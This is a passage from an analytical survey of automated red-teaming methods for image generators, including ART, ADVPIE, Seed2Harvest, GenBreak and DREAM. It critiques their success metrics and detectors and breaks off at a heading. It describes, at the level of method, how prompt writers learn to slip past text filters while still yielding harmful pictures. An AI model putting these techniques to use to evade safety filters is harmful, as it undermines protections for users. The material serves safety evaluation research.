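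Of the prompts in this experiment, the captions are the closest to ordinary use. The 248 accepted caption prompts produced 1,240 pictures. The detectors raised 24 flags in total, so they flagged at most 1.9% of the pictures. *ART* attributes these results mainly to oversensitive detectors. If the detectors together raised a false alarm on 1.3% of pictures, about 6.3% of prompts would count as successes even if every picture were harmless. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how often an ordinary user gets a harmful picture. ART's much higher rates come from a writer that steered towards a category of harm for 50 rounds.

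The counting rule also raises those rates. With five pictures and six detectors, each prompt has thirty chances to count as a success. In the sexual category on Stable Diffusion 1.5, no single detector flagged more than 11.6% of the pictures, yet 61.1% of the accepted prompts succeeded. Across all categories on that model, the most sensitive detector, Q16, flagged 20.7% of the pictures, while Stable Diffusion's built-in filter flagged 2.4%. That filter mainly detects nudity, so it was bound to pass most violent pictures. A user who relied on it would have seen nearly all the pictures that the other detectors flagged.

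Some of the images flagged as harmful may not be harmful. According to *ART*, images of violence and illegal activity were easier to produce because they contained guns, wars and ruins, but few people would call a picture of a ruin harmful. *RISE* (2026) later compared the detectors commonly used in this research with human labels and found that their precision was low.

The comparison between models is also hard to interpret. Stability AI had removed sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but ART succeeded 124 times out of 255 in the sexual category on both 2.1 and 1.5. Either removing them did little, or counting any flag on any of five pictures as a success was too crude to show the effect. Stable Diffusion XL did worst, and the researchers blame its larger network, which they think makes it more creative and therefore riskier. But the models differ in other ways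 too, so comparing three of them isn't enough to establish the cause.

The researchers also ran ART on FLUX.1-dev, a newer open model, where 72.7% of its accepted prompts succeeded. Prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a crowdsourced collection of the kind that Seed2Harvest later expanded, succeeded 61.4% of the time without being adapted to that model. For commercial products, the researchers only showed examples, in which ART's prompts produced nudity and blood on DALL·E 3 and violent pictures on Midjourney. These examples show that the products' filters sometimes let such pictures through, but we can't calculate how often without a count of the failed attempts.

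### ADVPIE: adapting without training

ADVPIE (Adversarial Probing for Implicit Vulnerabilities) uses two models whose weights never change, so it doesn't need a gallery of prompts or a day of training. The prompt writer is the version of LLaVA that ART used as the starting point for its guide. The judge is Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters.

ADVPIE learns only from the record of the run. After each picture, Gemma rates the prompt and the picture separately and explains its ratings in words. The writer receives the verdict on the picture, a list of the prompts that have produced the most harmful pictures so far, and a comparison of the last two attempts. The program also keeps an average score for every word or part of a word that the writer has used, and makes those with high averages slightly more likely in the next prompt. This bonus shrinks as a word recurs, which should reduce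 the kind of repetition seen in FLIRT. If a service refuses a prompt, the program lowers the scores of the words in it, so ADVPIE, unlike FLIRT, can learn from refusals.

Ma and colleagues define success with an indicator that is either 1 or 0. For a prompt $x$ and a picture $i$,

$$\Phi(x,i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the text judge rates } x \text{ safe and the image judge rates } i \text{ harmful}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

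The goal of a run is to maximize the sum of these values. A prompt that the text judge rejects adds nothing, even if its image is harmful. A harmless prompt with a harmless image also adds nothing. The sum counts successes regardless of how varied they are, so two near-identical successes add 2.

The search uses a looser score. Gemma rates the harmfulness of the text and the picture from −1 to 1, and the score is 0.8 times the picture's rating minus 0.2 times the text's rating. An openly harmful prompt scores 0.6 if the text and picture are both rated 1. An innocent prompt rated −1 scores only 0.52 if its picture is moderately harmful, with a rating of 0.4. The search would therefore favour the openly harmful prompt, although the indicator gives it 0 if the text judge correctly classifies the prompt as harmful.

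The paper also describes the text rating inconsistently. The formula treats a high rating as harmful, but the printed instructions to Gemma define 1 as completely safe. If the program used those ratings unchanged, it rewarded the wrong kind of text.

The drift towards explicit prompts appears in one of the paper's own tests, where OpenAI's text moderation rejected 45% of the prompts that ADVPIE wrote for sexual images.

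### How ADVPIE compares

For the main comparison, GPT-4o wrote 30 seed prompts in each of 11 categories. Each method ran for 20 rounds with three pictures per round. One harmful picture was enough for a success if the prompt had passed OpenAI's moderation. The targets included two versions of Stable Diffusion with extra safety training, two standard models and a commercial Stable Diffusion service. For the commercial service, any prompt it accepted counted as safe. The table gives the success rate in percent, first with Gemma as the image judge and then with LLaVA Guard, a model built to check pictures against a safety policy.

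| Target | Groot | ART | FLIRT | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11.6 / 9.4 | 21.3 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 24.1 | 30.5 / 24.7 |
| Safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 11.0 / 8.6 | 21.4 / 14.7 | 30.0 / 21.1 | 32.5 / 23.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 22.2 / 17.7 | 45.1 / 34.4 | 50.1 / 43.4 | 57.8 / 45.4 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 24.3 / 17.5 | 43.8 / 31.4 | 49.3 / 40.5 | 58.7 / 49.6 |
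| Commercial Stable Diffusion service | 22.6 / 18.3 | 40.1 / 30.1 | 38.3 / 29.0 | 50.5 / 38.0 |

ADVPIE comes first in nine of the ten comparisons. Gemma both guides ADVPIE's search and grades the results here, even though the paper describes the success indicator as independent of the guiding judge. This overlap doesn't seem to explain the ranking, because ADVPIE leads FLIRT on FLUX by about nine points whether the grader is Gemma or LLaVA Guard, which wasn't used in the search.

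The measured success rates depend on which judge scores the images. With a third image judge, Google's SafeSearch, which checks mainly for adult and violent content, every method's success rate was below 2% on every target. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, ADVPIE's success rate was 57.8% with Gemma as the judge and 1.7% with SafeSearch.

The judges' policy is also very broad. It covers political content such as elections and protests, health information, and advertising spam, so a picture of a polling station could count as harmful. Leaving out these three categories and deception would change ADVPIE's average on the commercial service only from 50.5% to 51.8%, so the result doesn't depend on them. Success rates vary widely between categories, however. For sexual images on that service, ART succeeded in 31.5% of cases and ADVPIE in 15.5%.

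Ma and colleagues removed parts of ADVPIE to see which ones mattered, testing the sexual category on the safety-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. The full system had a success rate of 37.7%, as judged by Gemma. The rate fell to 24.5% without the adjustment of word probabilities and to 27.3% without feedback from the judge. Removing only the guidance based on earlier scores lowered it to 21.8%, below the version with no feedback. Partial feedback seems to have misled the writer, since the text moderation accepted only 38% of the prompts in that version, compared with 55% for the full system. These results may not hold elsewhere because the test covered only one category and one target model.

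The rates also depend on how long the search runs. In another test on the same model, ADVPIE kept improving until about round 250, far beyond the 20 rounds in the table.

### When is a prompt harmless?

Both systems count a prompt as "safe" if no text detector flags it, so the choice of detector can matter a lot. In an example from *ART*, the three detectors that had filtered ART's training data flagged 7, 0 and 3 of Groot's 33 prompts in the hate category, while Llama Guard flagged 30. Without Llama Guard, most of these prompts would have counted as harmless. Llama Guard flagged only 43 of ART's own 1,785 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is reassuring, though all four detectors could miss the same harmful prompts.

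ADVPIE judges whether a prompt is harmless by using a single text detector, or by whether the commercial service accepts it. One of its printed runs starts with a parent explaining a doctor's visit to a child. By the second round, the prompt openly describes a bloody operation, and the service still accepts it. The indicator is 1 for this case, even though an ordinary user would hardly type that prompt by accident and a better prompt filter could stop it. The text condition was supposed to exclude such filter failures.

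An invented example shows how such misses inflate a result. Suppose a prompt writer produces 1,000 prompts, of which 700 are harmless and 300 are openly harmful. Harmless prompts lead to a harmful picture 10% of the time and openly harmful ones 80% of the time. The text detector accepts every harmless prompt but catches only 60% of the harmful ones. For simplicity, the image judge makes no mistakes.

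| Prompts | Written | Accepted by the text detector | Accepted, with a harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmless | 700 | 700 | 70 |
| Openly harmful | 300 | 120 | 96 |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 166 |

The researchers would report a success rate of 16.6%, when only 7.0% of the prompts were harmless and led to a harmful picture. More than half of the apparent successes come from the detector's misses. If $h$ is the share of prompts that are openly harmful, $r$ the detector's recall and $b$ the share of openly harmful prompts that lead to harmful pictures, then

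$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} + h\,(1-r)\,b$$

Raising the recall from 60% to 90% would lower the reported rate to 9.4%. Feedback pushes the rate up, because openly harmful prompts produce harmful pictures more reliably. A search that rewards accepted prompts for producing harmful pictures will therefore tend to write more of the harmful prompts that the detector misses.

Ma and colleagues gave samples of ADVPIE's results to the same three human annotators who judged FLIRT's. A majority agreed that the prompt looked benign and the picture was harmful in 11.0% to 15.0% of cases, depending on the model. At least one annotator thought so in 33.5% to 37.0% of cases. ADVPIE still beat the other methods on all four open models, so the human judgments support the ranking. Ma and colleagues also conclude that the prompts look genuinely benign and reliably produce harmful pictures, but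 majority rates of 11% to 15% are too low to support that.

Some of the gap between people and Gemma may arise because a prompt counts as a success if any of its three pictures succeeds. A rate of 58.7% on FLUX means that at least a third as many of the individual pictures, 19.6%, succeeded by Gemma's standard. The human majority found 11.0%, so if the annotators saw a random sample, the counting rule can't explain the whole gap. The same is true for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, but the rule alone could explain the gap on the two safety-tuned models. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers chose the sample. It also reports only the combined verdict on prompt and picture, so readers can't tell how many of the rejected cases had an openly harmful prompt and how many had a harmless picture.

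## Seed2Harvest: expanding human-written tests with helper prompts

FLIRT, ART and ADVPIE use a language model to invent tests from a few examples or a single caption, whereas Adversarial Nibbler collected tests invented by people. Google and several partners, including Harvard and Oxford, opened this public challenge in July 2023 and invited anyone to find implicitly adversarial prompts and explain how they worked. Participants submitted 6,105 prompts over four rounds.

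In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) had language models write 28 variations on each of 1,000 prompts from this collection. Their method, Seed2Harvest, uses helper prompts that each combine one human-written seed prompt with one strategy the researchers drew from the participants' notes. This lets a language model write many prompts based on human ideas it might not have come up with itself. The variations help a developer only if they still produce harmful pictures and also expose weaknesses that the originals missed. The evidence that they still produce harmful pictures is mixed, and the researchers hardly tested whether they expose new weaknesses.

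### How the public challenge worked

A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from several generators, without knowing which generator had made each one. If a picture was harmful, the participant could submit it, describe the harm in plain words, and identify the prompt's strategy, the type of harm, and the group of people targeted, if any. In the first round, 214 people tried about 12,000 different prompts, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pictures.

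The strategy notes matter because a list of successful prompts doesn't reveal the idea behind each one. But for half of the first-round submissions, participants ticked "no concrete attack used". These submissions are useful for studying accidents, since the person got a harmful picture without a deliberate trick, but they provide no strategy for a helper prompt.

Five professional raters then checked each submission. A participant earned a fifth of a point for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. ART and ADVPIE apply the same two conditions but use automated detectors instead of people. The organisers also multiplied each participant's points by a creativity score, which rewarded prompts that covered many subjects and kinds of failure. Even so, one participant supplied more than a third of the first round's submissions.

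The raters often disagreed with the participants about what was wrong with a picture. *Adversarial Nibbler* gives the first-round counts:

| Kind of harm | Pictures marked by participants | Marked by at least one rater | Marked by at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate | 36 | 119 | 4 |

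The organisers suspect that people's backgrounds strongly influence what they see as a stereotype. The task may also have contributed, because a rater looked at one picture, while a stereotype often shows only across many pictures from the same prompt, as in the earlier nurse example.

Many submissions also failed the condition on the prompt. At least three of the five raters called the prompt safe in 789 of 1,520 cases, and in about 470 of those, fewer than three called the picture safe. So about 31% of the submissions met both conditions by majority vote. This is higher than the 11% to 15% that Ma and colleagues' annotators found for ADVPIE, but the comparison favors the participants because they submitted only pictures they had chosen as harmful.

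Google's automated text classifiers flagged 31% of the prompts that lacked a majority of safe votes. The organisers think people noticed clues in the context that the classifiers missed. An automated check on the text, like the one in ART or ADVPIE, would therefore have let most of these prompts through.

### From 1,000 seeds to 27,650 prompts

After removing duplicates, Quaye and colleagues had 3,748 prompts. The sexual category was eight times as large as the hate category, and expanding the whole collection would have preserved that imbalance. So they chose 250 seeds for each of four categories (bias, hate, sexual and violent), drawing them from as many participants as possible.

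They then read the participants' notes and sorted them into seven strategies, which belong to four families:

- **Semantic** strategies use words that are vague or have more than one meaning.
- **Syntactical** strategies use sentence structures that image generators tend to misread.
- **Distributional** strategies change the people or places in a prompt to see whether the generator treats them differently.
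- **Visual** strategies rely on associations between things that look alike.

"Friday Prayers" is the paper's example of a vague prompt. It names no religion, and several faiths hold services on Fridays, but the generator drew only Muslims. Quaye and colleagues consider this a harmful stereotype because it leaves out the other faiths. But Friday is the main day of communal prayer in Islam, so others might call the pictures a sensible reading of the prompt. Disagreements like this may explain part of the gap between the participants and the raters.

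For each seed, the expansion works as follows:

1. Four language models (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1) receive the seed and one of the strategies. Each writes five variants, which makes 20.
2. A clustering program sorts the variants into four groups according to their meaning and keeps one from each group.
3. The program repeats this for all seven strategies, which leaves 28 prompts.

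Clustering makes unusual ideas more likely to be kept. Suppose the seed is an innocent prompt about a wedding, and the 20 variants describe eight garden weddings, six church weddings, four receptions and two town-hall weddings. If the program sorts them into these four groups, it keeps one of each. Four variants drawn at random would leave out the town hall 63% of the time. But the program compares only variants of the same seed and strategy, so two similar seeds can still lead to nearly identical prompts.

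With 1,000 seeds, the target was 28,000 prompts. The language models refused some of the more sensitive requests, so the final set contains 27,650. The researchers have withheld the set to discourage misuse.

Unlike the systems described so far, Seed2Harvest has no feedback loop. The prompt writers get no information about which variants produced harmful pictures. This prevents them from getting stuck repeating one success, as FLIRT did, but also from improving on a weak idea.

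The seven strategies also test for both misuse and accidents. Quaye and colleagues associate two strategies mostly with deliberate attacks and think the other five could occur in ordinary prompts. About eight of every 28 variants therefore imitate deliberate misuse, and the overall success rate combines them with the rest.

### Do the variations still work?

*Lexically-Constrained Automated Prompt Augmentation* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier version of the method. It expanded the human prompts with only two strategies, and the resulting prompts caused failures about 72% as often as the originals.

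For Seed2Harvest, the researchers ran every new prompt once on each of five generators (DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion), producing over 138,000 pictures. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the results don't show how often current products fail. Three classifiers screened the pictures: NudeNet, which looks for exposed body parts; Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, which checks for a list of sexual concepts; and Q16, which covers a wider range of content, including violence.

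The researchers compared the expanded set with the human originals and with prompts produced by two simpler uses of a language model. One used a helper prompt with a seed but no strategy. The other used a strategy but no seed, and frequent refusals limited that set to 1,050 prompts. The table shows the share of pictures that each classifier flagged.

| Source of prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
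|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% |
| Seed only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% |
| Strategy only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% |
| Seed and strategy (Seed2Harvest) | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% |

Quaye and colleagues describe the expanded set's success rate as comparable to that of the originals. The average rates across the three classifiers are close, 26% against 25%, but the rates on each individual classifier are not. The rate fell by a quarter on NudeNet and by more than a third on Q16, but more than doubled on the Stable Diffusion filter.

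The comparison with the originals has a more basic flaw. For the human prompts, the classifiers judged only the pictures that participants had already picked out as harmful, whereas they judged every picture from the expanded prompts. Suppose each picture from a certain prompt has a 10% chance of being harmful. A participant who sees twelve of them has a 72% chance of finding at least one to submit, and that one picture then represents the prompt in the test. An equally effective variation would have all its pictures judged, and only about 10% of them would be harmful.

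The 41.1% for the originals is therefore closer to an estimate of NudeNet's recall on the chosen pictures than to an attack success rate. The expanded prompts could be more effective than the originals, despite their lower rates on two classifiers. To find out, the researchers would have to run the original prompts on the same five generators and judge every picture.

The two simpler methods make a fairer comparison because their pictures were also new and unselected. Adding strategies to the seeds lowered the rate on NudeNet and Q16, and raised it only on the Stable Diffusion filter, from 3.0% to 36.3%. Quaye and colleagues argue that Seed2Harvest is more consistent across the classifiers, whereas the simpler methods mainly produce narrow kinds of failure such as sexual content, but this argument depends almost entirely on the Stable Diffusion filter.

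There are good reasons to distrust its results. NudeNet and the Stable Diffusion filter both look for sexual content, so a set of prompts that specialises in it should score highly on both. Yet on the pictures from the strategy-only prompts, NudeNet's rate was 34 times the filter's. This looks more like a disagreement between two detectors than a fact about the prompts. The results for each category of seed in the expanded set are also odd:

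| Category of seed | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion filter | Q16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 31.1% | 40.7% | 6.4% |
| Hate | 31.2% | 27.4% | 13.5% |
| Sexual | 35.6% | 39.6% | 6.2% |
| Violent | 25.5% | 37.6% | 20.5% |

Q16's rate was highest for violence, roughly as expected. But the Stable Diffusion filter flagged slightly more pictures from the bias seeds than from the sexual ones, and NudeNet's rates barely differed between categories. Either the variations drifted towards nudity whatever the seed was about, or many of the flags are false alarms. We can't tell which without human labels for a sample of the pictures.

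Adversarial Nibbler's organisers deliberately used generators with some safety filtering, which may explain the original prompts' low rate on the Stable Diffusion filter. If this filter was running during the challenge, participants would never have seen most of the pictures it flags, and so couldn't have submitted them.

None of the three classifiers can properly assess the "Friday Prayers" example. A picture of Muslims at prayer contains no nudity or violence, and the bias appears only when many pictures all show the same faith. Quaye and colleagues list bias among the things Q16 detects, but Q16 classifies each picture separately. A quarter of the seeds came from the bias category, so the reported success rates barely measure a large part of what the method was meant to test.

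The success rates also count every flagged picture, whether or not its prompt looks harmless. Some variations may be more explicit than their seeds, and a text filter could have blocked those prompts.

Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2026) extend the method to two more datasets, I2P and CoPro, in *Bridging the Scale Gap*, a newer version of the work. They report that the expanded prompts again had success rates comparable to the human ones, both on these datasets and on Adversarial Nibbler. If the human baseline still consists of preselected pictures, repeating the comparison on Adversarial Nibbler doesn't make it fairer.

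### Measuring coverage with entropy

The researchers' strongest evidence is that the expanded prompts are more varied. They used a program to extract the names of places, nationalities, and religious and political groups from each set of prompts, and counted them all as "locations". The original prompts contained 58 different names and the expanded set contained 535.

A plain count treats a name that appears once the same as one that appears a thousand times. The researchers therefore also calculated Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the mentions are spread. If $p_i$ is the share of all mentions that go to name $i$, the entropy is

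$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

and its unit is the bit. Four cities with a quarter of the mentions each give 2 bits. If one city gets 97% of the mentions and the other three get 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, although the count is still four. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives a more intuitive number, which is how many equally frequent names would produce the same entropy. For the even example, it is $2^2 = 4$. For the uneven one, it is about 1.2, because the set is almost entirely about one city.

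| Source of prompts | Different names | Entropy | Equivalent number of equally frequent names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human originals | 58 | 5.28 bits | 39 |
| Seed only | 186 | 6.34 bits | 81 |
| Strategy only | 130 | 5.99 bits | 64 |
| Seed and strategy (Seed2Harvest) | 535 | 7.48 bits | 179 |

By this measure, variety grew by a factor of 4.6, half the factor for the plain count of names. The expanded set names many more places but spreads its mentions less evenly. Its variety is equivalent to 179 equally frequent names, a third of the 535 it contains, compared with two thirds for the original set (39 of 58).

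Part of the growth comes from writing more prompts. The expanded set is nearly 28 times as large as the original, and a larger set usually contains more rare names. But the strategy-only set has almost the same number of prompts as the original and contains 130 names, compared with 58 in the original. Language models therefore seem to mention a wider range of places than the participants did, but measuring how much of the remaining difference is due to size would require a random sample of 1,000 expanded prompts.

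Two of the seven strategies in the instructions are to vary the place and to vary the group of people. The program counts both kinds of name, so a high score also comes partly from the language models following their instructions.

More importantly, entropy here measures the variety of places named in the prompts, not the variety of failures found. Suppose a generator draws every doctor as a man. A set of 179 prompts, each about doctors in a different country, would have an entropy of about 7.48 bits but reveal the same failure 179 times. Prompts that named no places could reveal a dozen different failures and still have an entropy of zero. The researchers also counted place names in all the prompts, including those that produced only harmless pictures.

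Varying the place is still useful when the generator's behaviour depends on it. If the generator shows doctors as men in 20 countries and as a mix of men and women elsewhere, a prompt that names no country could miss the problem. To measure this kind of coverage, researchers would have to record which places led to which failures. The 2026 version reports that geographic and demographic coverage grew about twentyfold on average across its three datasets. This increase is larger, but it still measures coverage rather than the number of new weaknesses found.

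### What still depends on people

Once the method was ready, the expansion took about 12 hours of computing, while collecting the seeds it depended on took months. The 12-hour figure also excludes the work of analysing the participants' notes. But the researchers can reuse the seeds and strategies, so each further expansion takes little extra work, for example when a new generator comes out.

Writing prompts this way takes so little effort that judging the pictures becomes most of the work. In Adversarial Nibbler, a rater spent a little over five minutes on each example. At that pace, one person would need about 11,500 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, to look at Seed2Harvest's 138,000 pictures once. Yes-or-no verdicts would be quicker, but the workload still explains why the researchers relied on classifiers, and why they know less about their pictures than Adversarial Nibbler's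 organisers know about their 1,518.

Language models are good at applying ideas systematically. According to Quaye and colleagues, the human prompts had not applied certain strategies to stereotypes or hate, and the helper prompts could fill these gaps by pairing every strategy with every seed. People rarely work through all the combinations. However, the researchers acknowledge that the result depends on the original seeds. If these lack variety, the expansion may repeat their biases instead of finding new weaknesses.

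The people who write the helper prompts also influence what a test finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model 45 versions of its instructions and used the resulting prompts against five language models. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as a typical change of target model (1.31). The experiment tested only language models, but the same problem could easily affect Seed2Harvest, where the researchers chose the four categories, the equal shares and the seven strategies. If such a test finds few failures of some kind, the reason may be the instructions as much as the safety of the image generator.

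Quaye and colleagues also caution that language models are trained mostly on English text, so they represent some cultures poorly, and that they can introduce stereotypes when they add a country or group to a prompt. A set of prompts can therefore mention 535 places and still describe many of them as an outsider would.

The challenge itself had this problem in its first round, when more than 70% of participants came from North America and Europe and almost none from Africa. For the second round, the organisers held events in Ghana and Nigeria, and 83 of the 111 participants came from sub-Saharan Africa. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) reports that about 3% of that round's prompts used African languages such as Yoruba, Igbo and Swahili. Some participants considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe, because people in their region associate cats with witchcraft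 and the picture could frighten children.

A classifier trained to find nudity or violence would pass that picture, and a language model that adds "Nigeria" to a prompt is not especially likely to try cats. For *Going PLACES* (2026), Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, several of whom organised Adversarial Nibbler, worked with local communities in the Global South to look for more harms of this kind. They found pictures that violated religious norms, ignored local customs or contained ominous symbols, none of which existing safety frameworks covered well. They conclude that testing needs local participants as well as scale. Once someone has reported such a case, a language model can write hundreds of variations on it, but the developer will also need a judge that recognises the harm.

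## GenBreak and DREAM: training a model to write the tests

Seed2Harvest gave its prompt writers no feedback on whether their prompts worked. FLIRT gave its prompt writer feedback, but only through the four examples in its helper prompt, which had no room for the rest of the run's history. Training instead adjusts the prompt writer's weights after each round to make successful kinds of prompts slightly more likely. Eventually the model writes such prompts without needing earlier ones as examples.

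The trained model can supply any number of new prompts, but the tester needs a model whose weights they can change and hours of computing before the first useful prompt. The result is also harder to check, because the tester has to sample many prompts from the trained model to find out what it has learned, whereas anyone can see what FLIRT's search has settled on by reading its four examples.

Training may make the wording of the helper prompt less important. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions affected a test's results nearly as much as the choice of target. When Li and colleagues trained DREAM with three different helper prompts, its success rates were 77.8%, 75.2% and 76.4%. But ChatGPT wrote all three prompts from the same one-line request, so the prompts were probably very similar.

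Li and colleagues presented DREAM at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, and *GenBreak* followed in June at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. Two related methods appeared in 2025 at ICCV, another vision conference. *AutoPrompt*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, uses a language model to attack generators without access to their internals, and claims to write prompts nearly a thousand times faster than earlier methods. Feedback-guided prompt iteration, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, fine-tunes a prompt-writing model on prompts that seem to have worked.

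### GenBreak's two stages

*GenBreak* criticises earlier attacks because some produced very harmful pictures from prompts that a filter would easily catch, while others got past the filters but produced pictures that were not really harmful. GenBreak looks for prompts that get past the filters and also produce very harmful pictures. It simulates a deliberate attacker, whereas ART looked for harmless prompts that an ordinary user might type.

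The language model first learns to imitate curated examples through supervised fine-tuning. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it writes its own prompts, a surrogate generator (an image model that stands in for the real target) produces images from them, and the training program rewards the prompts that did well.

Imitation comes first because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. If an ordinary language model almost never writes a successful test, the second stage has little to reward. Imitating examples should raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work.

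The language model is trained against a surrogate because training takes thousands of pictures, and a commercial service would charge for each one and might close the account. But the model then learns the surrogate's weaknesses, which the real target may not share. *GenBreak* reports that its prompts were still highly effective against commercial generators.

The model is rewarded for prompts that get past the filters, produce a harmful picture, read as coherent text and differ from other prompts. Without the reward for getting past the filters, it could learn to request harmful pictures openly, as FLIRT often did. It could also write innocent prompts if it weren't rewarded for producing harmful pictures. Coherence matters because filters can also reject nonsense. Li and colleagues tested MMA-Diffusion, which replaces fragments of words and often produces gibberish. On Stable Diffusion 1.5,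 91.0% of its prompts succeeded, but none did once they added a filter for unnatural text.

### Why rewarding success is not enough

Without the fourth goal, variety, a prompt writer could do very well on the other three with a single prompt. Suppose a model knows three kinds of prompts, set in hospitals, kitchens and factories, which make a generator fail 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Each kind makes up a third of its output at first. In this simplified example, each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its failure rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

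After 10 rounds, 72% of the prompts are set in hospitals. After 30 rounds, 97% are, and only about one in 2,000 is set in a factory. The test now covers one weakness instead of three, but the training appears to be going well because the overall failure rate has risen from 80% to nearly 90%. The same process also narrows the hospital prompts, so if one wording works slightly better than the others, the model ends up repeating it.

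This is mode collapse, which also affected FLIRT and the reinforcement learning of Perez and colleagues. It is harder to undo in a trained model than in FLIRT, where the tester can replace the examples at any time. If a trained model has almost stopped writing factory prompts, the tester has to train it further or return to an earlier copy.

A novelty term prevents this by making repetition expensive. In the invented example, let the reward for each kind of prompt be its failure rate minus 0.6 times its share of the output. The three rewards are equal when hospitals have half the output, kitchens a third and factories a sixth:

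$$0.9 - 0.6\times\tfrac{1}{2} \;=\; 0.8 - 0.6\times\tfrac{1}{3} \;=\; 0.7 - 0.6\times\tfrac{1}{6} \;=\; 0.6$$

At this point, the model gains nothing by writing more prompts of any one kind. The failure rate is 83%, about seven points below the collapsed model's, but the test still covers all three weaknesses. The penalty shouldn't be too large either, because with a weight above 2.4 instead of 0.6, the model would gain by writing prompts that never cause a failure, just because they are new.

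Li and colleagues measured this trade-off on a version of Stable Diffusion trained to suppress sexual images. Without a diversity term, DREAM succeeded with 90.8% of its prompts, and their average similarity in meaning was 0.70. With the term, the success rate fell to 76.4% and the similarity to 0.58.

### DREAM: learning a distribution of prompts

Li and colleagues define the goal of red-teaming as finding every prompt that makes the target system produce an unsafe picture. Nobody can list them all, so many earlier methods look for them one at a time. They revise a seed prompt until its picture is unsafe, save the result and start again with another seed. Li and colleagues object that this discards everything learned from the previous seed. They include FLIRT in this criticism, which is a little unfair because FLIRT keeps its successful examples from one iteration to the next.

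DREAM instead trains the prompt writer so that its output as a whole resembles the set of failing prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible prompt, and together these probabilities form a distribution, $p$. The ideal distribution, $q^*$, would give high probability to prompts that are good tests. Li and colleagues describe it with an energy function $E(x)$, which is low for good test prompts and high for bad ones:

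$$q^*(x) = \frac{e^{-\beta E(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $\beta$ determines how strongly the distribution favours low energy, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training tries to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q^*) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log p(x) - \log q^*(x)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}$ means the average over prompts drawn from the prompt writer. If we insert the first formula into the second, $\log Z$ is a constant that training cannot change. Dropping it and dividing by $\beta$ leaves a quantity to minimise:

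$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[E(x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log p(x)\right]$$

The last formula doesn't require a representative collection of failing prompts to train on, which nobody has. The program only has to draw prompts from the model, measure their energy and look up the probability the model assigned to them. Minimising the energy steers the model towards prompts that work, while the other term penalises it for concentrating its probability on a few of them.

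The energy has two parts. In the first, the vision-language model BLIP-2 scores how closely each picture matches a short description of the harm. Because the score is graded, training can reward a prompt for getting closer before it succeeds. The second is the average similarity between prompts, the diversity term whose drawback Li and colleagues measured. They needed it because the formula's existing penalty on concentration only encourages spreading probability over more prompts, and those could all be paraphrases of one idea.

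DREAM resembles reinforcement learning, since minimising energy is the same as maximising a reward, and the probability term acts as a bonus for unpredictable output. GenBreak also combines rewards for success and variety. Both differ more clearly from methods that improve one prompt at a time than from each other.

DREAM adjusts the weights by trial and error, because calculating the best adjustment exactly would take over two terabytes of memory for one batch of 32 prompts. The program shifts all the weights slightly in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the results. Each comparison is noisy, so DREAM averages several early in training and later combines each new one with earlier estimates. With about 12.8 hours of training, these refinements raised the success rate from 47.7% to 76.0%. The method needs only the finished pictures, so it also works for black-box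 testing.

### Why a distribution suits an audit

An auditor of an image generator wants to know how it fails, how often it fails across a broad set of tests, and whether a repair has helped. The auditor can't answer these questions from a single successful prompt. A model trained to write prompts can supply a large sample, then a new one after the repair. New prompts are a better check than the old ones, which the developer may have patched the system against one by one.

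Li and colleagues trained DREAM for about 12 hours for each target system. It then produced over 1,000 effective prompts in about five minutes. P4D, which improves each prompt separately, needs about 30 minutes per prompt, or three weeks for 1,000. DREAM was faster than FLIRT only when the tester needed more than 500 effective prompts.

Larger samples remain useful, since the success rate and similarity barely changed when Li and colleagues sampled up to about 6,000 prompts. A trained prompt writer can also serve as a starting point for the next audit. One trained on a safety-tuned model succeeded with 57.4% of its prompts on a second such model. Fifty more training steps raised this to 68.5%, close to the 72.1% reached by training from scratch for about 300 steps.

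An auditor can put a margin of error on such a success rate, but the training doesn't guarantee that the model covers every kind of failure. Suppose the prompts that cause failures form two equally large groups, and the model covers one perfectly but never writes a prompt from the other. The divergence that DREAM minimises is then only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The divergence in the opposite direction, from $q^*$ to $p$, would be infinite. The training therefore penalises the model heavily for writing prompts that don't cause failures, but only mildly for missing half of those that do. Human testers might find the prompts that the model misses.

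### What DREAM found

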